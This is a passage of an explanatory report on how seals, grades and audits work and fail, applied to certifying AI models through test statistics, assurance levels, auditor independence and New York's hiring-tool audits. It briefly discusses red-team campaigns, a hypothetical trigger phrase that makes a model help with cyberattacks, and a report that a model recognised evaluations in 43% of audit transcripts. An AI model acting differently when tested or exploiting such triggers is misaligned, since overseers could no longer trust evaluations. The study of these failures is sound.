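New York, which introduced letter grades in July 2010, had the opposite problem. Its grades varied a lot, but a restaurant's score at one inspection explained less than 2% of the variation in scores at the next, compared with about 25% in San Diego. Ho found almost no consistency even among restaurants that got an A both times, so restaurants cleaning up after a bad result is unlikely to be the full explanation. Inspectors may have applied New York's rules differently because the rules were complex.

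At their first inspection, 39% of New York restaurants got an A. Of those that scored just below that, in the B range, 38% got an A when inspectors returned. If each inspection gave out an A at random with a 39% chance, 63% of restaurants would get one within two inspections. The city reported that 69% had achieved an A and presented this as a sign of success.

Hygiene inspection scores can reflect actual contamination. barfblog's *Make it mandatory* describes research in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, where trained inspectors followed a consistent procedure and their scores tracked bacterial contamination in food samples. The samples provided a second measurement, as the back-checks did in Gujarat.

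### Why top grades fill up

When 99.9% of restaurants have an A, a B marks a restaurant as one of the worst in the city. Owners therefore have a strong reason to contest a B, and inspectors can avoid the dispute by not giving one. Each B that an inspector withholds makes the remaining ones more damaging, so the pressure grows as grades inflate. San Diego's restaurants could also pay $142 an hour for another inspection. Half of the restaurants that had scored below 90 were back above it within a week.

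In New York's restaurant inspections, 13 penalty points earned an A and 14 earned a B. Before the city posted letter grades, slightly more inspections ended with 14 points than with 13. Afterwards, a score of 13 was nearly three times as common as a score of 14.

Officials can also inflate grades by lowering the standard. Louisville, Kentucky, required 93 points for an A until January 2011, when it lowered the threshold to 90, and then to 85 that September. A customer who saw an A in the window at the end of that year could not know that the same kitchen might have missed one a year earlier.

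Grades can inflate even if everyone is honest. In the 1990s, the European Union introduced an energy label that rated appliances from A to G. As manufacturers made more efficient appliances, the top class filled up, and the EU added A+, A++ and A+++ instead of making an A harder to get. EU efficiency rules also barred ordinary new fridges rated below A+, so a shopper who chose an A+ fridge was buying from the worst class still on sale. In a choice experiment with German consumers, Heinzle and Wüstenhagen (2012) found that energy efficiency mattered less to people choosing a television when the label used plus signs than when it ran from A to G.

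In March 2021, the EU returned to an A to G energy label for fridges, washing machines and several other products. It set the new requirements so high that hardly anything qualified for an A at first. An appliance could drop from A+++ to C without using any more electricity. The law now calls for a review of the scale when 30% of the units sold in a category reach A, or half reach A or B.

Pass/fail seals such as Energy Star lose meaning in the same way if their requirements don't change. A graded label can distinguish a product that barely meets the minimum from one that far exceeds it, which also gives companies a reason to keep improving. But it has more boundaries at which a client can press for a favourable decision, and it works only if the measurements are precise enough to separate the grades. New York's inspections were so inconsistent that its three letter grades gave a false impression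 of precision.

A pass/fail seal is probably better than a graded one when tests are crude or when one threshold matters far more than any other. Where a scale is justified, the label should also give the share of products with each grade. People in San Diego would have quickly seen how little an A meant if restaurant labels had shown that 99.9% of restaurants received one.

### What people infer from a score

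San Francisco gives its restaurants a numerical score, which avoids the crowding behind a letter but leaves customers to work out what the number means. Kim and Martin (2021), in *What do consumers learn from regulator ratings?*, surveyed 1,149 Californians online and paid bonuses for accurate guesses about these scores. One question was how many restaurants in a given range had a "high risk" violation of the health code. The people who received no extra explanation guessed as follows:

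| Hygiene score | Average guess | Actual share with a high-risk violation |
|---|---|---|
| 96–100 | 13% | 0% |
| 86–90 | 18% | 27% |
| 81–85 | 22% | 76% |
| 71–75 | 33% | 91% |

The non-experts knew that lower restaurant scores meant more risk but badly underestimated how much more. Perhaps they read the scores like school marks, where 83 out of 100 is respectable. They also guessed that about half of restaurants scored above 85, when 82% did, so a restaurant with 83 points seemed close to average to them but was in the bottom fifth.

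Explanations helped only a little. Kim and Martin showed some participants how the scores were distributed and how the city described each range. Their average guess for the lowest range rose from 33% to 35%. Yet people cared about the scores, and on average would pay about $26 for a meal at their usual restaurant if it scored above 95, and $13 if it scored between 71 and 75.

A plain warning may work better than a score alone. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a field study with San Francisco and the review site Yelp, reports that purchase intentions for low-scoring restaurants fell by 12% relative to others when Yelp posted hygiene scores. They fell by a further 9% when Yelp added an explicit alert about poor hygiene, and restaurants with an alert became less likely to receive another. This gives AI certifiers a reason to state serious failures in words, since few buyers know whether 83 is a good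 score on a safety test.

### Experiments on AI seals

*Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI* (Scharowski, Benk and colleagues, 2023) reports an early survey experiment on AI seals with 302 Swiss adults. Each participant chose a low-stakes use of AI, such as recommending music, and a high-stakes one, such as medical diagnosis, and rated their trust in an imaginary system for each from 0 to 100. The researchers then introduced the Digital Trust Label, a real Swiss seal, and asked participants to rate the same systems again with the label. Average trust rose from 49 to 58 for high-stakes uses and from 67 to 73 for low-stakes ones.

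Because the same people gave ratings before and after learning about the label, some may have guessed what the researchers expected. More importantly, no participant saw a bad system or a seal awarded without real scrutiny, so the results would have looked the same if the label's auditors had approved everyone who applied.

The label's 35 criteria cover security, data protection, service reliability and fair treatment of users, but not how often the AI gives the right answer. People still put more trust in an AI for diagnosing illnesses or screening job applicants when it had the label. Some may have meant only that they trusted it with their data. But in interviews before the survey, some participants worried that a label without accuracy figures could lead to "blind trust". Of the 12 people interviewed, 11 understood "security" much as the label's owner did, but only two understood "fair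 user interaction" that way.

A reassuring word can affect people even if no certifier has approved its use. Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as "trustworthy" or "reliable"*, had 478 people read guidelines for AI in cars that used one of these two words. The choice of word made no significant difference to how people judged specific scenarios, but those who read "trustworthy" thought the technology would be easier to use and credited it with more goodwill. A system can be trustworthy and still be hard to use, so these readers inferred more than the word meant.

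Other experiments have found weaker effects. *In seal we trust?* (Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues, 2024) reports that seals generally did not change people's trust in an AI system, but did increase it among people who trusted the institution that issued the seal. Participants most wanted seals showing that someone had verified the system, but they understood those seals least. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025) cites a survey in which about 71% of investors who had used automated advisers called professional designations or certification very important in choosing a financial adviser. Demand for certification is weak evidence that people can use a seal well.

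*Bridging the Communication Gap* (2025) discusses the possibility that the results are mixed because labels work mainly for systems people already find moderately trustworthy. The Swiss results fit this, since trust rose more where it started near the middle of the scale. The before-and-after design may also have exaggerated the effect.

In most of these studies, people never used the AI. In *Certified But Imperfect*, a 2026 paper that the AI vendor OwnYourAI summarises, 644 participants did use an AI system, either with or without a certificate. The certificate made them more trusting and less vigilant at first, but this effect faded with experience. An unreliable system disappointed people more if it was certified, and this disappointment reduced their trust. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), an interview study of labels on AI-generated images, similarly suggests that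 people's trust is fragile once they notice wrong labels.

Users can lose trust in a seal when they see flaws in a certified model. But they rarely discover hidden safety flaws, so they have no reason to lose their initial trust in a safety seal.

### More trust and more accurate trust

A good seal should reduce people's trust in bad systems, but companies that sell seals like to show that seals increase trust. In the earlier example, 70% of AI models meet a safety standard, every developer applies for certification, and 95% of the good models pass. Suppose people know the 70% figure and rate each model by how likely they think it is to be safe. One certifier passes only 5% of bad models, and people read its seals and refusals correctly. Another gives every model a seal, which raises people's trust by nine points, about the same increase as in the Swiss survey's high-stakes scenarios.

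| What people see | Average trust in good models | Average trust in bad models | Average trust overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| No seal | 70 | 70 | 70 |
| An empty seal on every model | 79 | 79 | 79 |
| A strict certifier's seals and refusals | 93 | 15 | 70 |

Researchers who measured only average trust would conclude that the empty seal worked and the strict one did nothing. The strict seal leaves the average unchanged because people who already know the general rate gain as much confidence in some models as they lose in others. A rise in average trust could be an improvement if people had started out too suspicious, but researchers would need to know the true rate to tell.

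A better experiment would randomly assign people good or bad systems with a strict certifier's seal, a seal the researchers had invented, or no seal. Participants would estimate how likely each system is to meet the standard and be paid for accuracy. People who can read seals would respond strongly to the strict certifier's seal and ignore the invented one. If both seals raised trust equally, a company could save the cost of an examination by designing its own badge. Participants should give their estimates before using the system. Experience with the system corrected people's first impressions in *Certified But Imperfect*, but people don't get that kind of experience with hidden safety flaws.

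*Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) describes an experiment that used parts of this design. Lay users judged an AI's classifications of 15 skin lesions. The researchers varied how well the AI performed and what they told people about its limits, compared people's judgements with its actual performance, and paid a bonus for accurate estimates of quality. They did not study seals, but others could add genuine and invented ones to the same task.

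### Experts who read for others

Most people will never read an audit report, and they don't need to if someone they trust does. Suppose an expert charges $2,000 for the two days it takes to read a report on an AI model and compare it with reports on rival models. That is too much for most small businesses, but if 1,000 of them share a purchasing agent, each pays $2 for the review.

Experts can also find problems that no single report would reveal. A customer in San Diego who saw one A had no reason to be suspicious, but anyone with the full data could easily see the cluster of scores at exactly 90. Journalists at the Wall Street Journal and the New York Times noticed signs of the same pattern in New York before Ho studied it. An insurer that read 50 audit reports from one AI certifier could notice that nearly every model had barely met the minimum.

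Ho recommends that cities publish complete, machine-readable restaurant inspection records so that outsiders can check the programme and produce better summaries for the public. New York deserved credit for releasing its data, but the data left out restaurants that had closed, and the city seems to have replaced the original scores when restaurants won an appeal. A certifier that deleted failed tests after a developer appealed would make its own leniency very hard to detect. A later section covers which AI audit reports the law requires companies to publish.

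Different experts look for different things. Insurers care about losses they would have to cover, and a purchasing agent may concentrate on features its clients use. Journalists and consumer groups have more reason to look at harm to people who never bought the product. An expert paid by certified companies has the same conflict of interest as a certifier. But only a few careful readers need to spot a bad certificate if other buyers hear about it, much as a small group of observant consumers helps protect everyone who buys kosher food.

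### What a seal must show

A certifier should describe a seal's scope on the seal in ordinary words, because people otherwise make their own assumptions about what it covers. "Tested for help with cyberattacks" is much harder to misread than "trustworthy AI". If the certifier examined only the company's paperwork, the seal should include that too.

The seal also needs to show the model's version and the date of the examination. The Digital Trust Label is valid for three years, with two audits in that period, but a developer may change a model within weeks. If the seal shows the version, a buyer can at least see when the certified model is not the one on offer. The date also matters because standards change, as they did for the A in Louisville and the A on European fridges.

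If the certifier gives a grade, the seal should show the whole scale and how many comparable models did as well or better. The seal should also name the certifier, because otherwise a strict certifier's seal looks the same as a lax one's. Wischnewski and colleagues' results suggest that people use the name when they have an opinion of the certifier, though they may trust a famous institution that did little checking.

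The seal already carries more than most people will take in at a glance, so any further detail belongs in a public register that readers can open with a code on the seal. EU energy labels have had such a code since 2021. The register should be independent of the client, because clients control what they display. Some New York food businesses reportedly avoided posting their health inspection grades by registering as supermarkets or wholesalers, and one newspaper reader advised restaurants to hang their bright orange C in the sun until it faded. A register would also expose copied seals, such as the forged kosher certificates from Chinese plants.

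For experts, the register should hold the full report, or as much of it as is safe to publish, along with refusals, expired and withdrawn certificates, and the original results of any test the client appealed. A developer that failed twice before it passed could then no longer hide the failures from buyers. Business customers could have their purchasing software check the register before each renewal and warn them if the certificate had lapsed or the developer had changed the model.

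## What tests of an AI model can support

No certifier can list everything people will ask an AI model to do. The same model may write a birthday poem, summarise a patient's records or run commands on a company's servers. By contrast, an engineer who overloads an electrical plug, heats it and pulls on its cord then knows most of what could go wrong with it in a kitchen, and a kosher certifier can trace every ingredient in a cake mix.

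A model also changes more often than a plug. Developers release new versions frequently, and a single version behaves differently depending on the software around it. A developer can rewrite the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation), relax a filter or connect a new tool without changing the model. Brundage and colleagues call this "configuration drift". Such changes can matter a lot, since a model that can send emails can do more damage than one that can only draft them.

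Outside testers don't always see a new version before the public does. The UK AI Security Institute could not test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release in September 2026 because Anthropic did not send it the model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that the company had never skipped the institute before. The institute's tests of earlier versions are weaker evidence about the new one.

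Researchers also disagree about what counts as a failure of an AI model, so certifiers lack an agreed standard. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses three definitions. The narrowest counts only harmful answers, the next adds answers where the model should have refused, and the broadest adds gibberish. A developer that can choose the definition can report a lower failure rate without improving its model.

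### What a clean test shows

Suppose a certifier draws 3,000 independent test requests from the same mix that real users send, and the model handles all of them safely. If the model failed once in every 1,000 requests on average, the chance of it passing all 3,000 would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5%. The certifier can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because dividing three by the number of tests, when none fail, gives the upper limit on the failure rate.

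A failure rate of 0.1% still means 100,000 failures in 100 million uses. Lower rates are hard to tell apart with 3,000 tests:

| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 3,000 tests | Expected failures in 100 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Almost zero | 1,000,000 |
| 0.1% | 5% | 100,000 |
| 0.03% | 41% | 30,000 |
| 0.01% | 74% | 10,000 |
| 0.001% | 97% | 1,000 |

If the standard allowed a failure rate of at most 0.01% and the certifier required a model to pass all of 3,000 tests, a model that failed three times as often as allowed would still pass 41% of the time. A model exactly at the limit would fail at least one test, and lose its certificate, 26% of the time. The certifier would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to rule out a rate above 0.01% with 95% confidence, and about 300 million to rule out a rate above one in 100 million. Nobody needs that much certainty about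 rude replies, but even one failure in 100 million uses could be too many if the model gives instructions that could help someone build a biological weapon.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that tests work well for common failures and badly for rare ones. Suppose that 70% of models are good, the rest fail twice as often, and a test has 520 prompts, the size of a popular public set called AdvBench. If good models fail 0.5% of the time and bad ones 1%, a result with no failures raises a buyer's confidence that a model is good from 70% to 97%. If the rates are 0.05% and 0.1%, the same result raises it only to 75%.

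The limit also depends on the formula used to calculate it. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes certificates that use Hoeffding's inequality, which is more cautious. With this formula, 3,000 tests without a failure support only the claim that the failure rate is below 2.2%. The paper acknowledges that such caution could lead developers to retrain or abandon models that are safe enough. Under either formula, the true rate could still be above the certified limit.

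A certifier that sends 3,000 prompts has often run far fewer than 3,000 independent tests. Test writers tend to start from a few templates and vary the wording, and a model that handles one variant will probably handle the next. To correct for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts per template and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1, 3,000 prompts provide roughly as much information as 880 independent ones. If the model fails none of them, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is then about 0.34% instead of 0.1%.

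Models can also answer the same prompt differently each time. In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), models that seemed almost faultless after a few attempts at a prompt sometimes failed when the researchers repeated it more often. A certifier should therefore report how many answers it collected as well as how many prompts it used. Kaur notes that Anthropic reported in its model card for Claude 2, an early model, that four of 328 prompts had produced at least one harmful answer in five attempts. Readers can't work out from this what share of the 1,640 answers were harmful.

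### Attackers and changed conditions

The 0.1% limit applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose an odd phrase always makes a model help with a cyberattack, and one in a million ordinary requests contains it. A test of 3,000 ordinary requests has only a 0.3% chance of including the phrase. An attacker who discovers it can succeed every time by putting it in every request, and can post it online for others. The certifier's limit would still be correct for ordinary users.

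The limit can also fail without an attacker. Suppose a model mishandles 5% of medical questions and 0.01% of everything else, and 1% of the test requests are medical. Its overall failure rate in testing is 0.06%, and it has about a one in six chance of passing all 3,000 tests. A hospital that used it only for medical questions would see about 500 failures in every 10,000 uses.

Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful test prompts with 9,089 real requests to chatbots. The test prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as they were to the real requests. This may be fine if the test prompts resemble what attackers send, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check them against.

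Recent models often recognise that they are being tested, which makes good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour in use. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that this recognition seemed to influence Claude Mythos 5.2's choices in 43% of the transcripts from an Anthropic audit.

Certifiers can learn more about attacks by hiring skilled people to attempt them. Kaur gives a hypothetical example of a campaign that succeeds against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If it fails, the odds that the model is acceptable rise ninefold. For a rare harm, a fixed list would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence. But if the campaign also succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, its failure raises the odds only 1.5 times. The certifier must therefore know how its methods perform on both kinds of model, which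 it can learn by trying them on models it already knows to be unsafe or acceptable. Investigators tested Energy Star in a similar way by sending it applications for fake products. The certifier should also count each campaign as one test, even if the attacker sends a hundred prompts, because each prompt builds on the previous answers.

A certifier may still worry about kinds of failure it has never seen. A classic method estimates their likelihood from the number of kinds that appeared exactly once. If 3,000 sessions produced 15 such kinds, the chance that the next session will produce a new kind is roughly 15 in 3,000, or 0.5%.

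*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that puts an upper limit on the chance of failures not seen in testing. The limit stays valid no matter when the tester stops, whereas ordinary limits can mislead if a developer keeps testing until the results look good. In its basic form, the method assumes that requests come independently from one fixed mix. An extension covers cases where real use differs from the test in known ways, but attackers look for unknown differences. The method also limits only how often new failures occur, and a very rare failure could still be a disaster.

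### Four levels of assurance

Tests of a model's answers don't reveal what its developer does in private. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to describe how deeply an auditor has examined a company and how much confidence the auditor's conclusions deserve.

| Level | Duration | Typical access | What the audit could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Queries to several model versions, with and without safety filters; a few internal documents | Undisclosed systems, deception, abilities that take skill to bring out |
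| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Some of the model's internals, training and test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | Problems outside the samples, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | All models and their internals, any process or decision, continuous monitoring | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Everything above, plus hardware checks and unannounced inspections by several teams | Methods of evasion that nobody has thought of |

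An AAL-1 auditor mostly takes the company's word and can expect to find only glaring problems. An AAL-2 auditor repeats some of the company's tests, checks whether staff follow its policies, and confirms that the model examined is the one customers get. This should expose sloppiness and selective reporting, as long as the company isn't deceiving the auditor. PIP, the breast implant maker, deceived its certifier, and an AI developer that did the same might pass an AAL-2 audit.

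An AAL-3 audit should catch most deception, and someone other than the audited company must fund the audit. Brundage and colleagues concede that a very sceptical party still wouldn't rely on it when the stakes are highest. They designed AAL-4 for uses such as checking whether the United States and China were keeping an agreement on AI safety.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of current practice. They thought AAL-2 could be ready by mid-2026. AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027, but only if large investments began soon. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Their very rough cost estimates are $300,000 to $600,000 for AAL-1, $1 million or more for AAL-2, and several million dollars a year for the top two levels.

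By September, outsiders still mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, according to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*. But the heads of leading AI companies had committed to hosting assessors with access similar to an employee's. GovAI wants these assessors to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every quarter. They would first examine how developers monitor the AI agents they use internally, what those agents have permission to do, and whether the models have the intended goals and values.

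Assessors inside the company could find problems that an announced visit would miss. But they would spend months or years among the staff they assess, and the studies of factory audits suggest that familiarity can make an auditor less critical. Having a second team occasionally repeat their work would reduce this risk.

### Objections to the levels

A high assurance level gives readers confidence in the auditor's conclusion, but that conclusion may be modest. An AAL-4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer had run 3,000 tests exactly as it described. Readers would still know only that the failure rate was probably below 0.1% for requests like those in the tests. Deep access helps in other ways, such as letting an auditor examine a model without its safeguards, but even with deep access, a small sample can't provide evidence about very rare failures.

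Buck, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects that the framework combines the job of establishing facts, for example by trying to break into a company's systems, with the job of judging risk from all the facts together. The two jobs need different skills, and Buck doubts that the same organisation should do both. Brundage and colleagues partly answer this by letting a lead auditor hire specialists, although the lead auditor remains responsible for the whole audit.

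Buck also distinguishes audits that turn private evidence into public conclusions from those that rely only on facts their readers can see. The AAL proposal belongs to the first group, and Buck treats the choice between the two as an open question. The first approach protects commercial secrets, but if an auditor reports only that "based on private facts, things look ok", readers can't check the auditor's reasoning. Every seal requires some trust of this kind, but the problem is greater when few people can repeat the examination. Auditors should therefore publish the facts that are safe to publish and let an oversight body see the rest.

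A developer can also refuse access to information that would embarrass it. An auditor that makes its best guess about the missing information rewards the refusal, while one that assumes the worst may lose credibility. Buck recalls that the website AI Lab Watch initially gave Google a low security rating because Google had disclosed little, and that some Google DeepMind staff then took the site less seriously. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason. Reporting "access refused" as a separate result would help keep readers from confusing it with evidence of a defect.

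There are also practical objections. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, points out that few outside organisations can do rigorous assessments and that results are hard to compare without technical standards. Many contributors to Brundage and colleagues' paper work for organisations that assess or insure AI and could benefit if audits became common. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* that a badly designed assessment system might neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public.

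The levels also have no track record. Brundage and colleagues describe what each level should detect but report no measured false-pass rates. With a developer's consent, researchers could plant faults in its systems and count how many an AAL-1 team and an AAL-2 team each find. If AAL-2 teams found hardly more faults than AAL-1 teams, the extra cost of AAL-2 would be hard to justify.

### Separate grades for independence and evidence

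The AAL scale puts access, duration, methods and independence into a single number. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, propose three separate grades from 0 to 3 for audits of AI agents:

- *Who controls the auditor.* An audit gets 0 if the company reviews itself, 2 if the company pays an outside auditor and 3 if someone else appoints and pays the auditor.
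- *Which systems the auditor relies on.* The grade is low if an auditor uses AI built on the same model as the system it examines, because both may have the same blind spots.
- *Who could have altered the evidence.* An AI agent's own account of what it did gets 0, logs that its provider controls get 1, and records that nobody could have forged or changed unnoticed get 3.

The lowest grade becomes the overall grade. A fully independent auditor that relies on the developer's logs gets a 1 overall, because the developer could have altered them.

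The second grade matters more as auditors use AI. Suppose an AI agent and an AI auditor each miss 20% of faults. If their mistakes are independent, 4% of faults get past both. If the correlation between their mistakes is 0.5, 12% do, and if they always miss the same faults, 20% do and the auditor adds nothing. Additional auditors with the same weakness don't help much. At a correlation of 0.5, any number of auditors provides less information than two independent ones. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which nine AI judges from seven model families were worth only about two independent votes.

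An overall grade that equals the lowest of the three grades stops a company from advertising its auditor's independence while hiding weak evidence. But an audit whose grades rose from 1, 1, 1 to 3, 3, 1 would still get a 1 overall, so a certificate should show all three grades to make improvements visible.

Ghanem and Al-Bander say that their grades don't certify safety, since an independent auditor with excellent records can still ask the wrong questions. The grades also don't measure how much of the company the auditor saw, so they would work best alongside the AALs. A buyer could learn from the AAL that an auditor had spent months inside a company, and from the three grades that the company had paid the auditor and could have altered its logs.

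### What a certificate should state

Here is what a defensible certificate for an imaginary model might contain:

> Between 2 and 20 November 2026, the certifier tested version 4.1 of Heron with the system prompt, filters and tools that business customers receive. It sent Heron 3,000 independently chosen requests about computer security that the developer had not seen. No answer met the published definition of usable help with an attack. With 95% confidence, Heron gives such help in fewer than 0.1% of requests like these. Three expert teams, working separately, also tried and failed to obtain such help. Their methods had worked on nine of ten models known to be unsafe and on one of ten known to be acceptable. The certifier did not examine other risks, versions made for particular customers or the developer's internal use of Heron. The developer chose and paid the certifier. This certificate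 expires on 20 February 2027.

This is too long for a seal, but it would fit in a public register. Few developers now publish this much. Kaur reviewed nine public documents from leading developers and found only one result reported with both the exact number of harmful outcomes and the exact number of tests. The documents contained no explanation of how far the tests depended on one another.

A certifier's account of what it left out is as important as its results. Ghanem and Al-Bander want every important record to show whether the observation finished, what group it came from and what the examiner excluded. They cite a survey of 3,413 web addresses that excluded 82 because the readings might have been incomplete. In most of these cases, the measuring tool had stopped at its size limit. Anyone who took those readings for the whole page would have been wrong, even though nobody had tampered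 with them.

### When to suspend it

Brundage and colleagues recommend that certificates lapse automatically when the facts they rest on change. The certifier would list these facts in advance, along with the changes that trigger a review. Some events should clearly suspend a certificate until then:

- The developer releases a new version, adds a tool, gives the model new permissions or weakens a filter.
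- Someone finds a reliable way around the safeguards, or the model causes serious harm of a kind the certificate covers.
- An intruder steals the model and can run it without the developer's safeguards.
- The certifier learns that customers are using a different model from the one it tested, or that the developer withheld or falsified evidence.
- The certifier loses its accreditation or gains a financial interest in the developer.

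Smaller changes are harder to handle. A certificate would rarely be in force if every edited sentence in a system prompt suspended it, but developers allowed to decide for themselves which changes mattered would have reason to call most of them minor. Brundage and colleagues note that experts haven't agreed on which changes are large enough to matter. One solution is to keep the certificate in force after a small change if the model passes a quick automated retest, and to require experts to attack the model again only after larger changes.

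Frequent retests also make a false pass more likely. Suppose a developer releases 20 updates in a year, each with a true failure rate of 0.1%, and the certifier runs 3,000 new tests on each. Each update has a 5% chance of showing no failures, so the chance that at least one passes this way is 64%. The certifier can reduce this risk by running more tests or by considering recent versions' failures.

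A certifier that depends on its client's fees may hesitate to suspend a certificate, so the contract should state in advance what triggers a suspension, and the register should show any suspension immediately. Certificates still need expiry dates, because neither the certifier nor the developer will notice every change. Some laws also require regular reassessment (see later section).

### A model version or a developer's processes

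A certificate for a model version is specific and testable, but it quickly becomes outdated and provides little evidence about the rest of the company. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor could examine a well-protected public model and miss an internal one with fewer safeguards and more permissions. A company may also protect its public service well but store the model itself where thieves can reach it.

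A certificate for a developer's processes can stay useful through many model updates. The certifier might check whether the developer tests every version, whether anyone can stop a release, and what happens after an incident. But good processes can still produce an unsafe model. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) examine both processes and outcomes because assessing either alone is incomplete. They tried their method on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool that helped a public agency allocate housing, and found problems specific to each. They did not try to show that better processes cause better outcomes, and two cases would have been too few to show it.

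Process certificates also have a sampling problem. A developer might make 20 major release decisions in a year. If a certifier checks all of them and finds that staff followed the rules every time, it knows a lot about that year. But 20 decisions without a violation only support 95% confidence that staff will break the rules in less than 14% of future decisions. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that documents can also mislead, because they describe how a safeguard should work and staff may do something else. Interviews and unannounced checks help reveal the difference.

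A hospital that wants a model to draft letters to patients needs a certificate for the version it will use, tested with the same tools and system prompt. An insurer that covers everything a developer does has more use for a certificate of the developer's processes, including security and internal use of models. The two kinds of certificate could support each other. A process certificate could require the developer to send every new version for testing before release and to tell customers when a version's certificate lapses. The certifier could then check each release against the list of tested versions, and a release missing from that list would be evidence that the developer had broken its own rules.

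## AI audits and seals in use

In July 2023, New York City became the first place to require independent bias audits of commercial software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. The law, Local Law 144, is much narrower than most plans for auditing AI, but it has been in force long enough for researchers and a state auditor to check how employers responded.

### New York's audits of hiring tools

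An employer may use a covered tool only if an auditor has examined it for bias within the past year, as *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) explains. The employer must also publish information about the audit and notify job candidates.

The audit measures an "impact ratio". *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines this as the rate at which a tool selects people from one race or gender category, divided by the highest rate for any category. If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. American regulators often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum. An employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool, though doing so may break other discrimination laws. The ratio also doesn't measure whether the tool picks good candidates, so a tool that chose people at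 random would score close to 1.

With few applicants, the ratio of selection rates is mostly noise. Suppose an unbiased tool gives each applicant a 20% chance of selection, and 50 men and 50 women apply. The lower selection rate will be less than 0.8 times the higher one more than half of the time, just by chance.

The city's rules leave a lot to the auditor, including how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. They don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring decision. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), by people who carry out such audits, adds checks of the employer's governance and risk assessment to the required statistics. Two audits under the same law can therefore differ greatly in depth.

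The rules define a bias audit as "an impartial evaluation by an independent auditor". The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. An audit fee doesn't count as a financial interest, so the employer or the vendor can choose and pay the auditor. Gujarat's pollution auditors could have met a similar test under the old system, when they were making up readings.

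Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, had 155 students search the websites of 391 employers for audits of automated hiring tools. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may still have been following the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the rules cover a tool only if it largely replaces human judgement, for instance by counting for more than any other criterion. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet that description, and outsiders can't see how they decided.

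Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. This could mean the tools were fair, but an employer with a bad result had good reason to stop using the tool or to conclude that the law didn't cover it. The published audits are therefore weak evidence about hiring tools in general, just as a seal is weak evidence when clients can hide that they were refused one.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law, and in December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of its work from July 2023 to June 2025. The department had found one case of possible non-compliance among 32 companies. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), the comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found 17 possible cases. Although these were only possible violations, a few borderline cases can't explain so large a gap. The comptroller's review was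 in effect a check on the regulator, and it is the closest any AI audit law has come to Gujarat's back-checks.

DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints as well as its reviews. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the department has committed to adopting most of the recommendations. More active enforcement should help, since complaints are a poor way to find violations here. A job candidate who doesn't know that software rejected them has no reason to complain. But the department will still struggle to catch employers that quietly decide their tools are exempt, unless it asks to see how those tools work.

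### Certificates for management systems

Anthropic and AWS hold certificates for ISO/IEC 42001, a voluntary standard for how a company manages AI. The company must set a policy, assess its risks, assign responsibilities, audit itself and correct what it finds. It also decides which of the standard's suggested controls apply to it and must justify leaving any out. The certifier checks whether this management system exists and whether staff follow it.

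A certificate runs for three years, with a smaller check every year. Suppose two developers hold one. The first refuses to release a model that helps with cyberattacks in more than one test in 10,000, while the second allows up to one in 100. Both can pass, as long as each follows its own process. The buyer learns that somebody at each company is responsible for the decision, which is useful, but does not learn which model is safer.

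Certifiers with another service to sell also acknowledge that ISO/IEC 42001 certification does not test how AI agents behave. Schellman, the first certifier that ANAB accredited for the standard, says AIUC-1 complements it because AIUC-1 also tests "how AI agents actually behave". Buyers who see only a badge are less likely to learn about this limit.

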